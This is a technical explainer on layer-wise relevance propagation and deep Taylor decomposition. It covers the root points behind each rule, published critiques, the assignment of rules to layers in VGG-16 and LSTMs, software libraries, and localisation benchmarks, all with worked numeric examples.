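Samek and colleagues explain why Taylor expansion works poorly when applied to a deep network in one step. The gradient is noisy, and few of the many possible root points are both close to the input image and look like real images. Some functions also have no useful first-order terms. For example, the first-order terms of x · y are zero at the origin, so the expansion there contains only the joint term.

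Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time. The relevance of neuron k is a complicated function of the activations below it, because they determine everything that happens in the layers above. The theory replaces this function with a simple model, the neuron's activation times a constant c_k:

R_k ≈ a_k c_k = max(0, Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k) · c_k

The model is exact for the output neuron, with c_k = 1, because that neuron's relevance is its activation. If all the layers above k use LRP-0, c_k is the derivative ∂f/∂a_k.

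Now choose a reference point ã at which neuron k is active or just about to switch off, and let ã_k be its activation there. Between ã and the actual activations, the ReLU is linear. Raising a_j by one unit raises the modelled relevance by w_jk c_k, so the expansion has no higher-order terms:

a_k c_k = ã_k c_k + Σ_j (a_j − ã_j) · w_jk · c_k

Each term of the sum is the relevance that k sends to one lower neuron j. The remainder, ã_k c_k, reaches no input. This remainder is zero at a true root point, so the neuron passes on all its relevance.

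### The root point behind each rule

For an active neuron without a bias, c_k = R_k / z_k. Choosing a rule then amounts to choosing ã.

- LRP-0 uses the origin, ã = 0. The message to j is a_j w_jk c_k, which equals (z_jk / z_k) R_k.
- LRP-ε uses ã = δ · a with δ = ε / (a_k + ε). Every difference a_j − ã_j is then a_j · a_k / (a_k + ε), and the message becomes z_jk R_k / (z_k + ε). The remainder is δ R_k, exactly the relevance that ε absorbs. Strictly speaking, this reference point is not a root, because the neuron is still active there.
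- LRP-γ lowers each input with a negative weight by t · a_j and each input with a positive weight by (1 + γ) · t · a_j. The pre-activation falls by t (z_k + γP) and reaches zero at t = z_k / (z_k + γP). Substituting this t gives the gamma rule.
- α1β0 lowers only the inputs with positive weights, by t · a_j each, and reaches zero at t = z_k / P. The other inputs do not move, so their messages are zero.

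Neurons A and B have three inputs with activation 1, so their reference points are easy to compare with the data point (1, 1, 1):

| Rule | Reference point for A | Distance from data | Reference point for B | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.73 | (0, 0, 0) | 1.73 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1.30 | (0.91, 0.91, 0.91) | 0.16 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | (0.12, 0.12, 0.29) | 1.43 | (0.91, 0.91, 0.93) | 0.15 |
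| α1β0 | (0.4, 0.4, 1) | 0.85 | (0.98, 0.98, 1) | 0.03 |

This explains B's huge LRP-0 scores geometrically. B is barely active, so a small change to its inputs would reach a root point and switch it off. LRP-0 instead uses the origin as its root point, so it multiplies a large displacement by a large constant, c_k = 30. The other rules multiply the same constant by a small displacement.

*Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* derives α1β0 only for ReLU neurons with positive inputs and a negative bias. If A had a bias of +3, its pre-activation would be 6 and the search would end at (−0.2, −0.2, 1), which contains negative activations that a ReLU layer cannot produce.

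The same theory yields special rules for the input layer, where negative values are possible.

### Why α2β1 has no derivation

Samek and colleagues list the alpha-beta rule as outside the theory except when α = 1 and β = 0. For example, α2β1 gives A's inputs scores of +4.8, +1.2 and −3. For these to be first-order terms, the root point would have to be (−0.2, −0.2, −0.5), which is again outside the range of a ReLU layer because ReLU outputs cannot be negative. B's scores do correspond to an admissible root point, (0.96, 0.96, 0.98). In general, the α2β1 root point of an active neuron without a bias has no negative coordinates only if N is at least half of P.

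No choice of reference points justifies α2β1 for every neuron, because none justifies it for a neuron with no negative contributions. Neuron D, for example, receives a relevance of 3 and passes down 6 under α2β1, so the remainder of the expansion would have to be −3. But the modelled relevance of an active neuron cannot be negative when c_k is positive.

### Is a nearer root point better?

Samek and colleagues use the distance to the root point to explain why some rules work better than others. LRP-0's root point is the origin, which is far from the data, so they expect the rule to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. They attribute the greater stability of LRP-ε to its nearer root point, which they say puts the explanation in a better context.

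Distance alone cannot be the criterion, however. As ε grows, the reference point of LRP-ε approaches the data point, and the inputs receive almost no relevance. Requiring a true root does not solve the problem. The nearest root of neuron A is about (0.43, 0.86, 1.29), at a distance of 0.65, and gives the inputs relevances of +2.29, +0.14 and +0.57. The third input gets positive relevance even though it lowers the neuron's activation, because it would lower the activation even more at the root point. α1β0 also has nearer root points than LRP-γ, yet its maps for different classes look almost the same.

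### A factor that is not constant

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined the assumptions behind these derivations in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They object that c_k cannot be constant over all inputs, because another input can produce a completely different output and therefore a different relevance. They say it could be constant locally if the root point stays in the region where the network's gradient does not change.

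For example, suppose an output neuron subtracts the activation of neuron G from that of neuron A, with a_A = 3 and a_G = 1. The output is 2, and α1β0 assigns all of it to A, so c_A = 2/3. Under the model, A's relevance should be 1 when a_A falls to 1.5, and zero when a_A reaches zero. The actual relevance is a_A − 1, which is 0.5 when a_A = 1.5 and already zero when a_A = 1.

Samek and colleagues defend the approximation by writing out the factor. If the layer above j uses LRP-γ and has no biases, the factor of neuron j is

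c_j = Σ_k (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) · z_k / (z_k + γP_k) · c_k

The formula depends on the activations through z_k and P_k, which are sums over many lower neurons, and it then sums over the upper neurons k. Samek and colleagues argue that these two nested sums weaken the effect of the activations, so treating c_j as constant is reasonable. Since c_k is exactly 1 at the output, they apply the argument to each lower layer in turn. They make similar arguments for LRP-0 and LRP-ε.

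The argument is plausible for a wide layer in which one activation changes slightly, but weaker when contributions nearly cancel. Reducing the third contribution by 1 per cent changes the fraction z_k / (z_k + γP_k) by about 0.2 per cent for neuron A at γ = 0.25, but by 44 per cent for neuron B. A root search also changes many activations at once. The searches for LRP-0 and LRP-ε scale all activations equally, which leaves the fraction unchanged in a network without biases. The searches for LRP-γ and α1β0 change the balance between positive and negative contributions, and so change the fraction.

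### Root points outside the linear region

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and its gradient is constant within each one. Outside the input's region, the gradient may be very different, and the error of a first-order expansion can be arbitrarily large. In a deep network the regions can be tiny, so the input's region may not contain a root point.

Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the space for root points, though it was meant to avoid the difficulties of expanding the whole network. At each layer, a valid root point must still lie in the linear region of the rest of the network, from that layer to the output. They add that the practical rules do not ensure this.

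The 2015 theory required biases of zero or less so that the origin would be a root point. Sixt and Landgraf respond with the example of a neuron whose bias is −1. Its output at the origin is zero, but its gradient there is also zero, so the origin is in a different region from any input that activates the neuron.

One test of the rules used a network with three ReLU layers, ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. The weights were random and the biases zero or negative. The test calculated root points for 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, and checked whether the gradient at each root point matched the gradient at the input. Matching gradients are necessary for two points to lie in the same linear region, but not sufficient. Each of the four rules tested, including LRP-0, α1β0 and LRP-γ with γ = 1, failed this check for at least one root point. Some root points had the same network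 output as the input, so comparing the two could not explain that output.

One untrained network is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee valid root points, but it gives little idea of how much error this causes in a trained network. Some of the cases counted as invalid may be harmless. For example, neuron B is switched off at A's α1β0 root point, (0.4, 0.4, 1), so the gradient of a network containing both neurons can change. But if an output neuron adds up weighted activations and uses LRP-0, A's relevance does not depend on B and A's expansion remains exact.

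The paper's pseudocode moves each root point in proportion to the neuron's relevance, whereas the formula in the main text uses the pre-activation. For neuron B, with a relevance of 3 and a pre-activation of 0.1, the pseudocode would move the point thirty times too far. If the experiment also used relevance, misplaced root points account for some of the failures.

Sixt and Landgraf also considered smooth activation functions, which have no linear regions. With these functions, the expansion would produce derivatives of increasingly high order, up to the number of layers. They do not know how such chains of derivatives behave.

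### Too much freedom in choosing root points

Even when the root points are valid, there is still a choice to make. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the root points stay fixed when the activations change slightly, the layer-by-layer expansion reduces to the gradient of the whole network times the difference between the input and its root point. If that root point is the origin, the result is gradient × input, the noisy method the theory was supposed to improve on.

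If the root points move with the activations, the result also depends on how they move. Under α1β0, A's first input has a root coordinate of 0.4 and a relevance of (1 − 0.4) · 4 = 2.4. To pass this relevance further down, the exact recursion uses the rate at which it changes with the input's activation. If the root coordinate stays at 0.4, the rate is 4. If the coordinate moves twice as fast as the activation, the rate is 4 · (1 − 2) = −4, and the other coordinates can adjust so that the point remains a root. The two choices give the input the same relevance for this image but send relevance of opposite sign to the layer below. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that suitable root points could justify any explanation.

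The practical rules avoid this ambiguity by treating c_k as constant, but the earlier objection then applies again. Someone must also still choose among LRP-0, LRP-γ and α1β0. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players. Four axioms determine Shapley values uniquely, whereas deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set of axioms.

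Deriving a rule from the theory also does not ensure that its maps depend on the class being explained. Sixt and colleagues had already shown why α1β0 maps lose this dependence. Arras and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this might matter only in networks with very many layers, because α1β0 had highlighted the right objects when they tested it on a network that answered questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network to 93 per cent accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. The maps did not visibly change when they explained a wrong answer instead of the correct one, but they did change when the network was asked a different question.

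They attribute the effect of the question to the network's design. The network combines an encoding of the question with every pair of positions in an 8 by 8 grid of image features, so the question changes the activations that α1β0 uses to divide relevance. The maps could therefore highlight the object a question was about without showing what supported one answer over another.

### A game that covers the whole alpha-beta family

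*Playing the Network Backward* derives the general alpha-beta rule, which deep Taylor decomposition does not. It describes the backward pass as a game between two players who start at the output and move towards the input. Play stops at an inactive neuron. At an active neuron, it continues along either a positive or a negative contribution, and a negative one passes the turn to the opponent.

The player whose turn it is chooses the next neuron. The payoffs are logarithms of the contributions, and an entropy term rewards spreading the choice over several neurons. At the standard strength of this term, the best strategy is to choose each neuron with probability proportional to its contribution. From neuron A, the positive branch leads to the first input with probability 4/5 and to the second with probability 1/5, while the negative branch always leads to the third.

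The constants α and β weight the two branches. With a relevance of 3 and α2β1, the inputs receive 2 · 4/5 · 3 = 4.8, 2 · 1/5 · 3 = 1.2 and −1 · 3 = −3, as before. The theorem extends this to whole ReLU networks. An input's relevance is the output times the difference between the weighted visits during one player's turns and those during the other's. The theorem does not require a root point, so it avoids the negative coordinates that ruled out α2β1. Weakening the entropy term concentrates the choice on the largest contributions and produces new rules outside the alpha-beta family.

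In the game, the small ε that programs add to both alpha-beta denominators represents an option to leave, with a payoff of log ε. Its effect differs from that of the ε in LRP-ε because it is added to P and N separately, not to their difference. At ε = 0.5, neuron B loses about 9 per cent of the relevance on each branch, compared with 83 per cent of its total under LRP-ε. Neuron C, whose contributions are small but barely cancel, loses about 81 per cent on its positive branch.

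The main theorems cover gradients, which come from a related game, and the alpha-beta family, but not LRP-γ. *Playing the Network Backward* also cautions that more than one game can be defined for the same network, and that other games may give other insights. Users still have to choose α and β, much as users of deep Taylor decomposition have to choose root points.

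## Which rule suits which layer of a convolutional network?

Each rule's weakness matters more in some layers than in others, so practitioners usually combine several rules in one network. They call an assignment of rules to layers a composite. The usual composite for an image classifier uses LRP-0 or a very small ε at the output, then LRP-ε, then LRP-γ or LRP-αβ in the lower convolutions, and finally a special rule for the pixels.

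### From the class score down

The backward pass begins in the dense layers, which turn image features into class scores. In their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, Samek and colleagues reserve LRP-0 for simple functions such as the very top layers. VGG-16 has only three dense layers, so gradient noise has few layers to build up across.

Negative evidence is especially useful in the dense layers, because similar classes share much of their positive evidence. Suppose three neurons respond to towers, stone walls and crosses. They contribute +5, +4 and −3 to the "castle" score, and +5, +4 and +3 to the "church" score. LRP-0 gives the cross neuron negative relevance for "castle" and positive relevance for "church". α1β0 would give it no relevance for "castle". The layers below can carry negative relevance from the dense layers down to the pixels, even if they use α1β0.

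The upper convolutional layers are further from the output, so their gradients are noisier. LRP-ε suits them because it damps neurons with a weak net input, which *EVO-LRP* (2025) describes as suppressing irrelevant variation. The rule also keeps the ratio of positive to negative relevance within each neuron, which preserves much of the evidence that separates the classes.

In the convolutional layers near the input, the effect of a single pixel is hard to determine. Many filters there detect edges by adding the brightness on one side of a line and subtracting it on the other. Two filters that detect opposite edges give the same pixel opposite signs, so its total effect on the class score may be a small difference between large sums. LRP-γ and LRP-αβ favour positive contributions, which spreads relevance over the whole group of pixels that form the edge.

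Some secondary sources reverse this order. The survey by Sarpong and Commey assigns the gamma rule to the upper layers of deep classifiers, but the code in Montavon's tutorial applies it to the layers nearest the image, and Julia-XAI lists it among the rules for lower layers. Negative evidence helps to tell classes apart in the dense layers, and gamma would weaken it there.

### Rules for the pixels

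The first layer needs a different rule because its inputs can be negative. Before VGG-16 receives an image, the tutorial's code subtracts an average from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. In the red channel, this turns the darkest value into −2.12 and the brightest into 2.25. A medium tone becomes zero, so LRP-0 would give a pixel of that tone no relevance.

The zB rule measures each pixel against the lowest and highest values it can take, l_i and h_i:

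R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij − l_i w⁺_ij − h_i w⁻_ij) / (Σ_m (x_m w_mj − l_m w⁺_mj − h_m w⁻_mj)) · R_j

The sum in the denominator runs over all the inputs m of neuron j. The term w⁺ equals the weight when it is positive, w⁻ equals the weight when it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. The numerator is never negative. For a positive weight it is w_ij (x_i − l_i), which grows as the pixel gets brighter, and for a negative weight it is w_ij (x_i − h_i), which grows as the pixel gets darker.

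Two simpler rules do not use the pixel values. The w² rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to the squared weights, and the flat rule divides it equally.

Neuron H has three pixels as inputs, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Their values are 0.5, −0.5 and −1 and their weights are +4, +2 and −2, so the contributions are +2, −1 and +2. The neuron has a relevance of 3 to share:

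| Rule | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | +2.31 | −1.15 | +1.85 |
| zB | +1.64 | +0.27 | +1.09 |
| w² | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Flat | +1 | +1 | +1 |

LRP-γ makes the second pixel's score more negative because the input is negative. Under zB, this pixel receives a small positive score because it is dark but still brighter than black. The third pixel, which is black and has a negative weight, receives relevance because a brighter pixel there would have lowered the neuron's activation.

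The same effect appears in Montavon's maps of handwritten digits. Two horizontal bars of empty background next to a "3" are red. He explains that the digit would probably turn into an "8" if those pixels were different.

The zB and w² rules both come from deep Taylor decomposition. The zB rule uses a root point that is a possible image. For neuron H, this point is about (0.09, −0.64, −0.45), with all three values between −1 and 1. The w² rule uses the nearest root point without limiting its values, so it suits inputs without natural bounds. In Julia-XAI's formula for zB, the bias terms cancel, so the bias absorbs no relevance.

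The bounds affect the result, so they should match the actual range of the pixels. With bounds of −3 and 3, neuron H's scores would be 1.56, 0.56 and 0.89. As the bounds move further apart, the scores approach 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75, which are proportional to the absolute weights, and depend less on the image.

According to Samek and colleagues' chapter, the flat rule is appropriate for showing which region a neuron takes input from, rather than which features in that region contributed. A first-layer neuron in VGG-16 takes input from only 3 by 3 pixels, so using the flat rule there blurs the map very little. Using it in several of the lowest layers gives a coarser map.

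### Pooling and batch normalisation

Max-pooling layers have no weights. The usual treatment gives all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation, but Montavon's tutorial treats max pooling as average pooling during the backward pass. Suppose a group of four neurons has activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the pooled neuron has a relevance of 4. The usual treatment gives the first neuron all 4 units. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so LRP-0 shares the relevance in proportion to the activations, as 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Sharing the relevance is steadier when two activations are nearly equal, because a small change in the activations can't move all the relevance from one neuron to the other.

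Samek and colleagues' chapter also recommends the linear-layer rules for layers that actually use average pooling. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* instead divides the relevance evenly. In the example, each neuron would receive 1 unit, including the inactive one, which contributed nothing.

Batch normalisation needs preparation before the backward pass. In a trained network, it multiplies each channel by a fixed number g and adds a fixed number d. If it follows a convolution with weights w and bias b, a single convolution with weights g · w and bias g · b + d computes the same result. Andéol and colleagues merged the two layers this way before applying LRP, as did *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2022), which used α1β0 in the convolutions and LRP-ε in the top dense layer.

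Merging batch normalisation into the convolution matters because most of the rules expect a ReLU directly after each linear layer. For example, neuron E has contributions of +4 and −5, so its pre-activation is −1. If batch normalisation then adds 3, the ReLU receives 2 and the neuron is active. LRP-γ with γ = 0.25 divides by 5 − 5 = 0 if it is applied to the convolution alone. After merging, the 3 is a positive bias, which the rule increases to 3.75, and the denominator is 5 + 3.75 − 5 = 3.75. With a relevance of 2, the inputs receive +2.67 and −2.67 and the bias receives 2.

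*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Zennit library makes such changes temporarily, with components called canonizers. Users can also pass relevance through batch normalisation unchanged, which is simpler, but neuron E would still have a negative pre-activation and a positive relevance to redistribute.

### The VGG-16 recipe

VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, arranged in five blocks that each end in max pooling, followed by three dense layers. Montavon's code for explaining the "castle" score follows a 2019 overview of LRP that he wrote with colleagues, and it assigns the rules as follows:

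| Layers, from the output down | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Three dense layers | LRP-0 | 10⁻⁹ added to prevent division by zero |
| Blocks 5 and 4 (six convolutions, two pooling layers) | LRP-ε | ε = 0.25 times the root mean square of the layer's pre-activations |
| Blocks 3 and 2 and the rest of block 1 (six convolutions, three pooling layers) | LRP-γ | γ = 0.25 |
| First convolution | zB | Bounds set to the darkest and brightest value of each colour channel |

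The pass starts with the castle score of 11.0. The dense layers spread this score over a 7 by 7 grid with 512 channels at each position. Montavon sums the relevance over the channels and plots it at four stages, on grids of 7 by 7, 28 by 28, 56 by 56 and 224 by 224. The explanation becomes sharper at each stage, and the zB rule then carries it to the pixels.

LRP-ε absorbs much of the relevance. If every neuron on a path through the eight layers of blocks 5 and 4 has a pre-activation equal to its layer's root mean square, only 17 per cent of the relevance remains. The pixel scores therefore probably sum to much less than 11.0. The gamma rule changes nothing in the three lower pooling layers, because their activations and weights are all non-negative.

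No single rule would give the finished map, with its red castle outline and blue traffic sign. LRP-0 in every layer would produce dense speckle. A strong ε in every layer would remove most of the speckle, but its damping through all 13 convolutions would leave relevance on only a few pixels. Using α1β0 throughout would give more complete outlines but no blue. LRP-γ throughout would keep some blue but weaken it from the first dense layer onwards. The composite avoids this by favouring positive contributions only once relevance reaches block 3.

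The theory does not determine at which layer to switch rules. Switching from ε to γ after block 4 is a practical choice for this network, and a network with a different depth may need a different switching point.

### Computing the rules with gradients

The four steps that compute LRP-0 also work for most of the other rules, with small changes. Here a is the layer's input, w and b are its weights and bias, R is the relevance from above, and ρ is a function that modifies the parameters:

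```
1.  z = layer output for input a, with rho(w) and rho(b), plus eps
2.  s = R / z
3.  c = gradient of sum(z * s) with respect to a, with s held constant
4.  R_below = a * c
```

The third step computes c_j = Σ_k ρ(w_jk) s_k. This sum is awkward to write out for a convolution because each weight connects many pairs of positions. But z_k is a weighted sum of the activations, so c_j is the derivative of Σ_k z_k s_k with respect to a_j, which software such as PyTorch can compute automatically.

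The program must hold s constant while it takes the gradient. If s varied with z, the product z · s would always equal R, and its gradient would be zero. For the same reason, the program must also hold ε constant if it computes ε from the root mean square of z.

Changing the rule then means changing one or two lines:

| Rule | Change to the four steps |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Leave the weights unchanged and add a tiny ε in step 1 |
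| LRP-ε | Add a larger ε in step 1 |
| LRP-γ | Replace w by w + γ · max(0, w) in step 1, and treat b in the same way |
| α1β0 | Replace w by max(0, w) in step 1, and treat b in the same way |
| α2β1 | Run the steps once with only the positive parameters and once with only the negative ones, then subtract the second result from twice the first |
| zB | In step 1, run the image with w, the darkest image with w⁺ and the brightest image with w⁻, and subtract the last two outputs from the first; combine three gradients in the same way in step 4 |

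The changes for α1β0 and α2β1 assume non-negative inputs. In the tutorial, ReLU layers simply pass their relevance down unchanged.

Applying these rules adds little computing time. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues measured 204 LRP explanations per second for VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and runs the network again each time. They estimated that LRP takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

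### Ready-made composites

Zennit users can choose a finished composite instead of assigning rules by hand. Its EpsilonGammaBox composite uses LRP-ε in dense layers, LRP-γ in convolutions and zB in the first convolution. EpsilonPlusFlat replaces LRP-γ with α1β0 and zB with the flat rule. The table compares their default settings with the VGG-16 recipe:

| Layers | Montavon's recipe | EpsilonGammaBox | EpsilonPlusFlat |
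|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | LRP-0 | LRP-ε, ε = 10⁻⁶ | LRP-ε, ε = 10⁻⁶ |
| Upper convolutions | LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 times the root mean square | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | α1β0 |
| Lower convolutions | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | α1β0 |
| First convolution | zB | zB | Flat |

An ε of one millionth only prevents division by zero, so both composites effectively use LRP-0 in the dense layers. They differ from Montavon's recipe mainly in the upper convolutions, where neither filters out weakly active neurons. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses the same three rules as EpsilonGammaBox and calls γ = 0.25 the common value.

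Users can change these settings. Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* shows how to set γ to 0.5 and how to replace the fixed ε with one of 0.1 that scales with the layer's values. The tutorial loads networks with random weights by default. In its printed run, the network misclassifies a photograph of a lighthouse, so the heatmaps from that run demonstrate the software but can't be used to judge the quality of the composites.

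The Julia library RelevancePropagation.jl accepts either a list of rules, one per layer, or a composite. Its individual rules have the same default ε and γ as Zennit's composites, but its alpha-beta rule defaults to α2β1, so a user who wants α1β0 has to request it. According to Julia-XAI's *API Reference*, the library sets the starting relevance to 1 unless the user turns this off. A castle map from this library therefore distributes a total relevance of 1 instead of 11.0, and comparing two maps doesn't show which class had the higher score.

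iNNvestigate, a library for TensorFlow and Keras, also implements LRP alongside other methods. Anders and colleagues say that it makes applying several methods to an existing Keras network straightforward, but that its structure makes adding custom rules or combinations difficult. They wrote Zennit, so they are comparing it with a competitor.

Researchers in other fields have adopted similar combinations. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, uses LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutions, and adds a version with the flat rule in the lowest layers. It cites Kohlbrenner and colleagues for the view that such a composite is best practice for deep convolutional networks. However, according to *EVO-LRP*, implementations rarely use composites, and LRP with default settings may give noisy or diffuse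 maps.

### An unfamiliar network

A composite designed for VGG-16 may not suit a network with a different structure. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues' chapter falls back on α1β0, which has no free parameter, in every hidden layer. The chapter adds that α1β0 has worked very well for deciding which parts of a convolutional network to remove. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) also describes using α1β0 in every hidden layer as a default that can replace composites in computer vision.

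The default covers only hidden layers, so the input still needs its own rule if its values can be negative. The α1β0 maps for different classes look alike, so a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another should at least switch the dense layers to LRP-0.

Some researchers search for better settings automatically. According to *EVO-LRP*, earlier searches improved heatmaps considerably but often tried only one type of rule with a fixed list of settings. *EVO-LRP* uses an evolutionary search instead.

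### Recurrent and text networks

Researchers usually use LRP-ε to explain networks for text. These networks represent each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that can be positive or negative, whereas LRP-γ and the usual α1β0 assume non-negative inputs. Samek and colleagues report in their chapter that LRP-ε works well on a convolutional network that classifies texts. To get one score per word, researchers add up the relevance of all the numbers in the word's embedding.

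A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps information in memory cells. LRP passes relevance backwards through these steps as if they were layers. Several studies used LRP-ε for the weighted sums inside an LSTM, where activations can be negative, and passed relevance through the activation functions unchanged.

LSTMs also multiply neurons together, which none of the rules so far can handle. A gate with a value between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal and so controls how much of it gets through. Suppose a gate of 0.2 multiplies a signal of 0.9, and their product has a relevance of 1. Researchers have proposed three ways to share it:

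| Rule | Relevance of the signal | Relevance of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-all: everything to the signal | 1 | 0 |
| LRP-prop: in proportion to the two values | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| LRP-half: equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LRP-prop can suffer from the same cancellation as LRP-0, because it divides by the sum of the signal and gate values. If the signal were −0.21, the sum would be −0.01, so the signal would receive 21 and the gate −20.

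LRP-all treats the gate like a weight. The gate still influences the explanation, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, which reduces the relevance the product receives from above. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues derive the rule from deep Taylor decomposition by choosing a root point where the signal is zero and the gate keeps its value. They also report that LRP-all clearly outperformed the other two rules in comparisons on standard LSTMs, although the others can have advantages in LSTMs with a modified design.

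The chapter combines these rules in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. The part that processes the question uses LRP-all for products and LRP-ε with ε = 0.001 elsewhere, and the part that processes the image uses α1β0. For questions that ask for a count, LRP most often ranked "what", "how" and "many" among its top three words, while gradient × input most often ranked "things", "objects" and "the". An ε of 0.001 probably filters little, so this difference more likely comes from how LRP handles the gates and activation functions.

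## What do experiments show about the choice of rule?

The usual composites for convolutional networks came from theoretical arguments and visual impressions. Kohlbrenner and colleagues noticed that researchers had justified them only by looking at the heatmaps, so they tried to measure the benefit. The benefit is harder to measure than a classifier's accuracy because nobody knows the correct heatmap for a trained network, so experiments measure properties that a correct heatmap would probably have.

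### Three kinds of measurement

A localisation test measures how much of the relevance falls on the object. If the positive scores in a heatmap for "dog" sum to 10, and 6 lies inside a box around the dog, the dog's share is 0.6. A high share is evidence of a good heatmap only if the network relies on the dog. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point to classifiers that miss a cow on a beach, or report sheep in a green, hilly landscape that has none. If a classifier recognises sheep partly by the hills, a correct heatmap would mark the hills and get a low share.

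A deletion test, such as the blurring experiment of Binder and colleagues, measures how far the class score drops as one removes the regions with the highest relevance. A common summary is the average drop over all steps, including the untouched image. If the score goes from 10 to 6, 3 and 2, the average drop is (0 + 4 + 7 + 8) / 4 = 4.75. A worse ordering of the same regions might give scores of 9, 7 and 2, for an average drop of 3.

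This test does not assume that the object matters, but the altered images may look unlike anything in the training data, and the network may react to the alteration itself. The test also measures how the score changes, whereas LRP divides up the current score. Suppose a castle has two towers and the class score stays the same as long as one is visible. A map that marks both towers is reasonable, but deleting only one of them does not lower the score.

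The third approach is to construct the data so that the researchers know which parts determine the right answer. However, a network may solve the task in an unexpected way or fail to solve it, and a heatmap that highlights those parts would then misrepresent how the network reached its output.

### The composite on photographs

Kohlbrenner and colleagues ran localisation tests on two image classifiers, CaffeNet and the deeper VGG-16. They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs from the Pascal VOC 2007 collection. Many of these show several kinds of object, so the experiment covered about 15,000 pairs of an image and a class. They tested VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which have one labelled class each.

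The main measure, µ, is the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box. A second measure, µw, corrects for the size of the box:

µ = R_in / R_tot

µw = µ · S_tot / S_in

R_in and R_tot are the positive relevance inside the box and in the whole image, and S_in and S_tot are the areas of the box and the image. A map that spreads relevance evenly has a µw of 1. If the box covers a tenth of the image and contains 0.3 of the positive relevance, µw is 3, but if it covers four fifths of the image and contains 0.9 of the relevance, µw is 1.125. The average of µw therefore depends heavily on small objects.

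One test replaced either the object or its surroundings with average colours to check that the networks relied on the objects. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the surroundings did, especially when the object was small. This supports the use of µ but does not show what its correct value is. If a network took 70 per cent of its evidence from the object, a map with a µ of 0.9 would be less accurate than one with a µ of 0.7.

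The composites used LRP-0 or a very small ε in the dense layers and one version of alpha-beta in the convolutional layers. Some also used the flat rule in the first layer.

| Rules | VOC µw | VOC µ | ImageNet µw | ImageNet µ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite with α2β1 and flat | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite with α2β1 | 2.475 | 0.504 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite with α1β0 | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
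| Composite with α1β0 and flat | 2.598 | 0.535 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| α2β1 in every layer | 1.843 | 0.452 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| α1β0 in every layer | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| Evenly spread relevance | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

(Two ImageNet rows in the paper carry the label for uniform α2β1, and none carries the label for the α2β1 composite without the flat rule. The assignment above, with the higher µw going to the composite, fits the paper's claim that composites did better, but it is an inference.)

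On VOC, every composite beat every uniform rule on both measures. Uniform α1β0 did worst because its maps tend to mark all the objects in a picture, whichever class the map is meant to explain. On ImageNet, LRP-0 fell to last place among the rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to shattered gradients, noting that VGG-16 has 21 layers by their count and CaffeNet only 13.

The ImageNet results support composites less clearly. On µw, the α1β0 composite at best matches uniform α2β1. On µ, uniform α1β0 scores higher than the α1β0 composite, 0.699 to 0.690. But the composite scores higher for boxes that cover up to a quarter of the image, 0.347 to 0.306, and also for boxes that cover up to half. The uniform rule's overall advantage must therefore come from objects that fill more than half the image, where ignoring the class lowers a map's score only slightly.

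Results for Guided Backprop, a gradient method that passes back only positive values, show the same weakness in µ. Its maps for a dog and a cat in one picture looked nearly alike, yet it had a higher µ on ImageNet (0.710) than all but one composite.

Both measures also ignore negative relevance, which is where the rules differ most. The study did not include the gamma rule. It left the epsilon rule out of the table because that rule gave the same results as LRP-0, which means ε must have been too small to filter anything.

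### A benchmark on which α1β0 did best

Arras and colleagues wanted a test in which the background could not matter, so they generated 10,000 images, each showing three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, along with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns a single object, and the program that drew the image also recorded which pixels belong to that object. Another 100,000 questions involve comparisons, counting or relations between objects.

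The network was a relation network, the kind that Sixt and Landgraf later used in their reply. It had four convolutional layers for the image, an LSTM for the question and seven dense layers that combined them. Its accuracy on the simple questions was 98.2 per cent.

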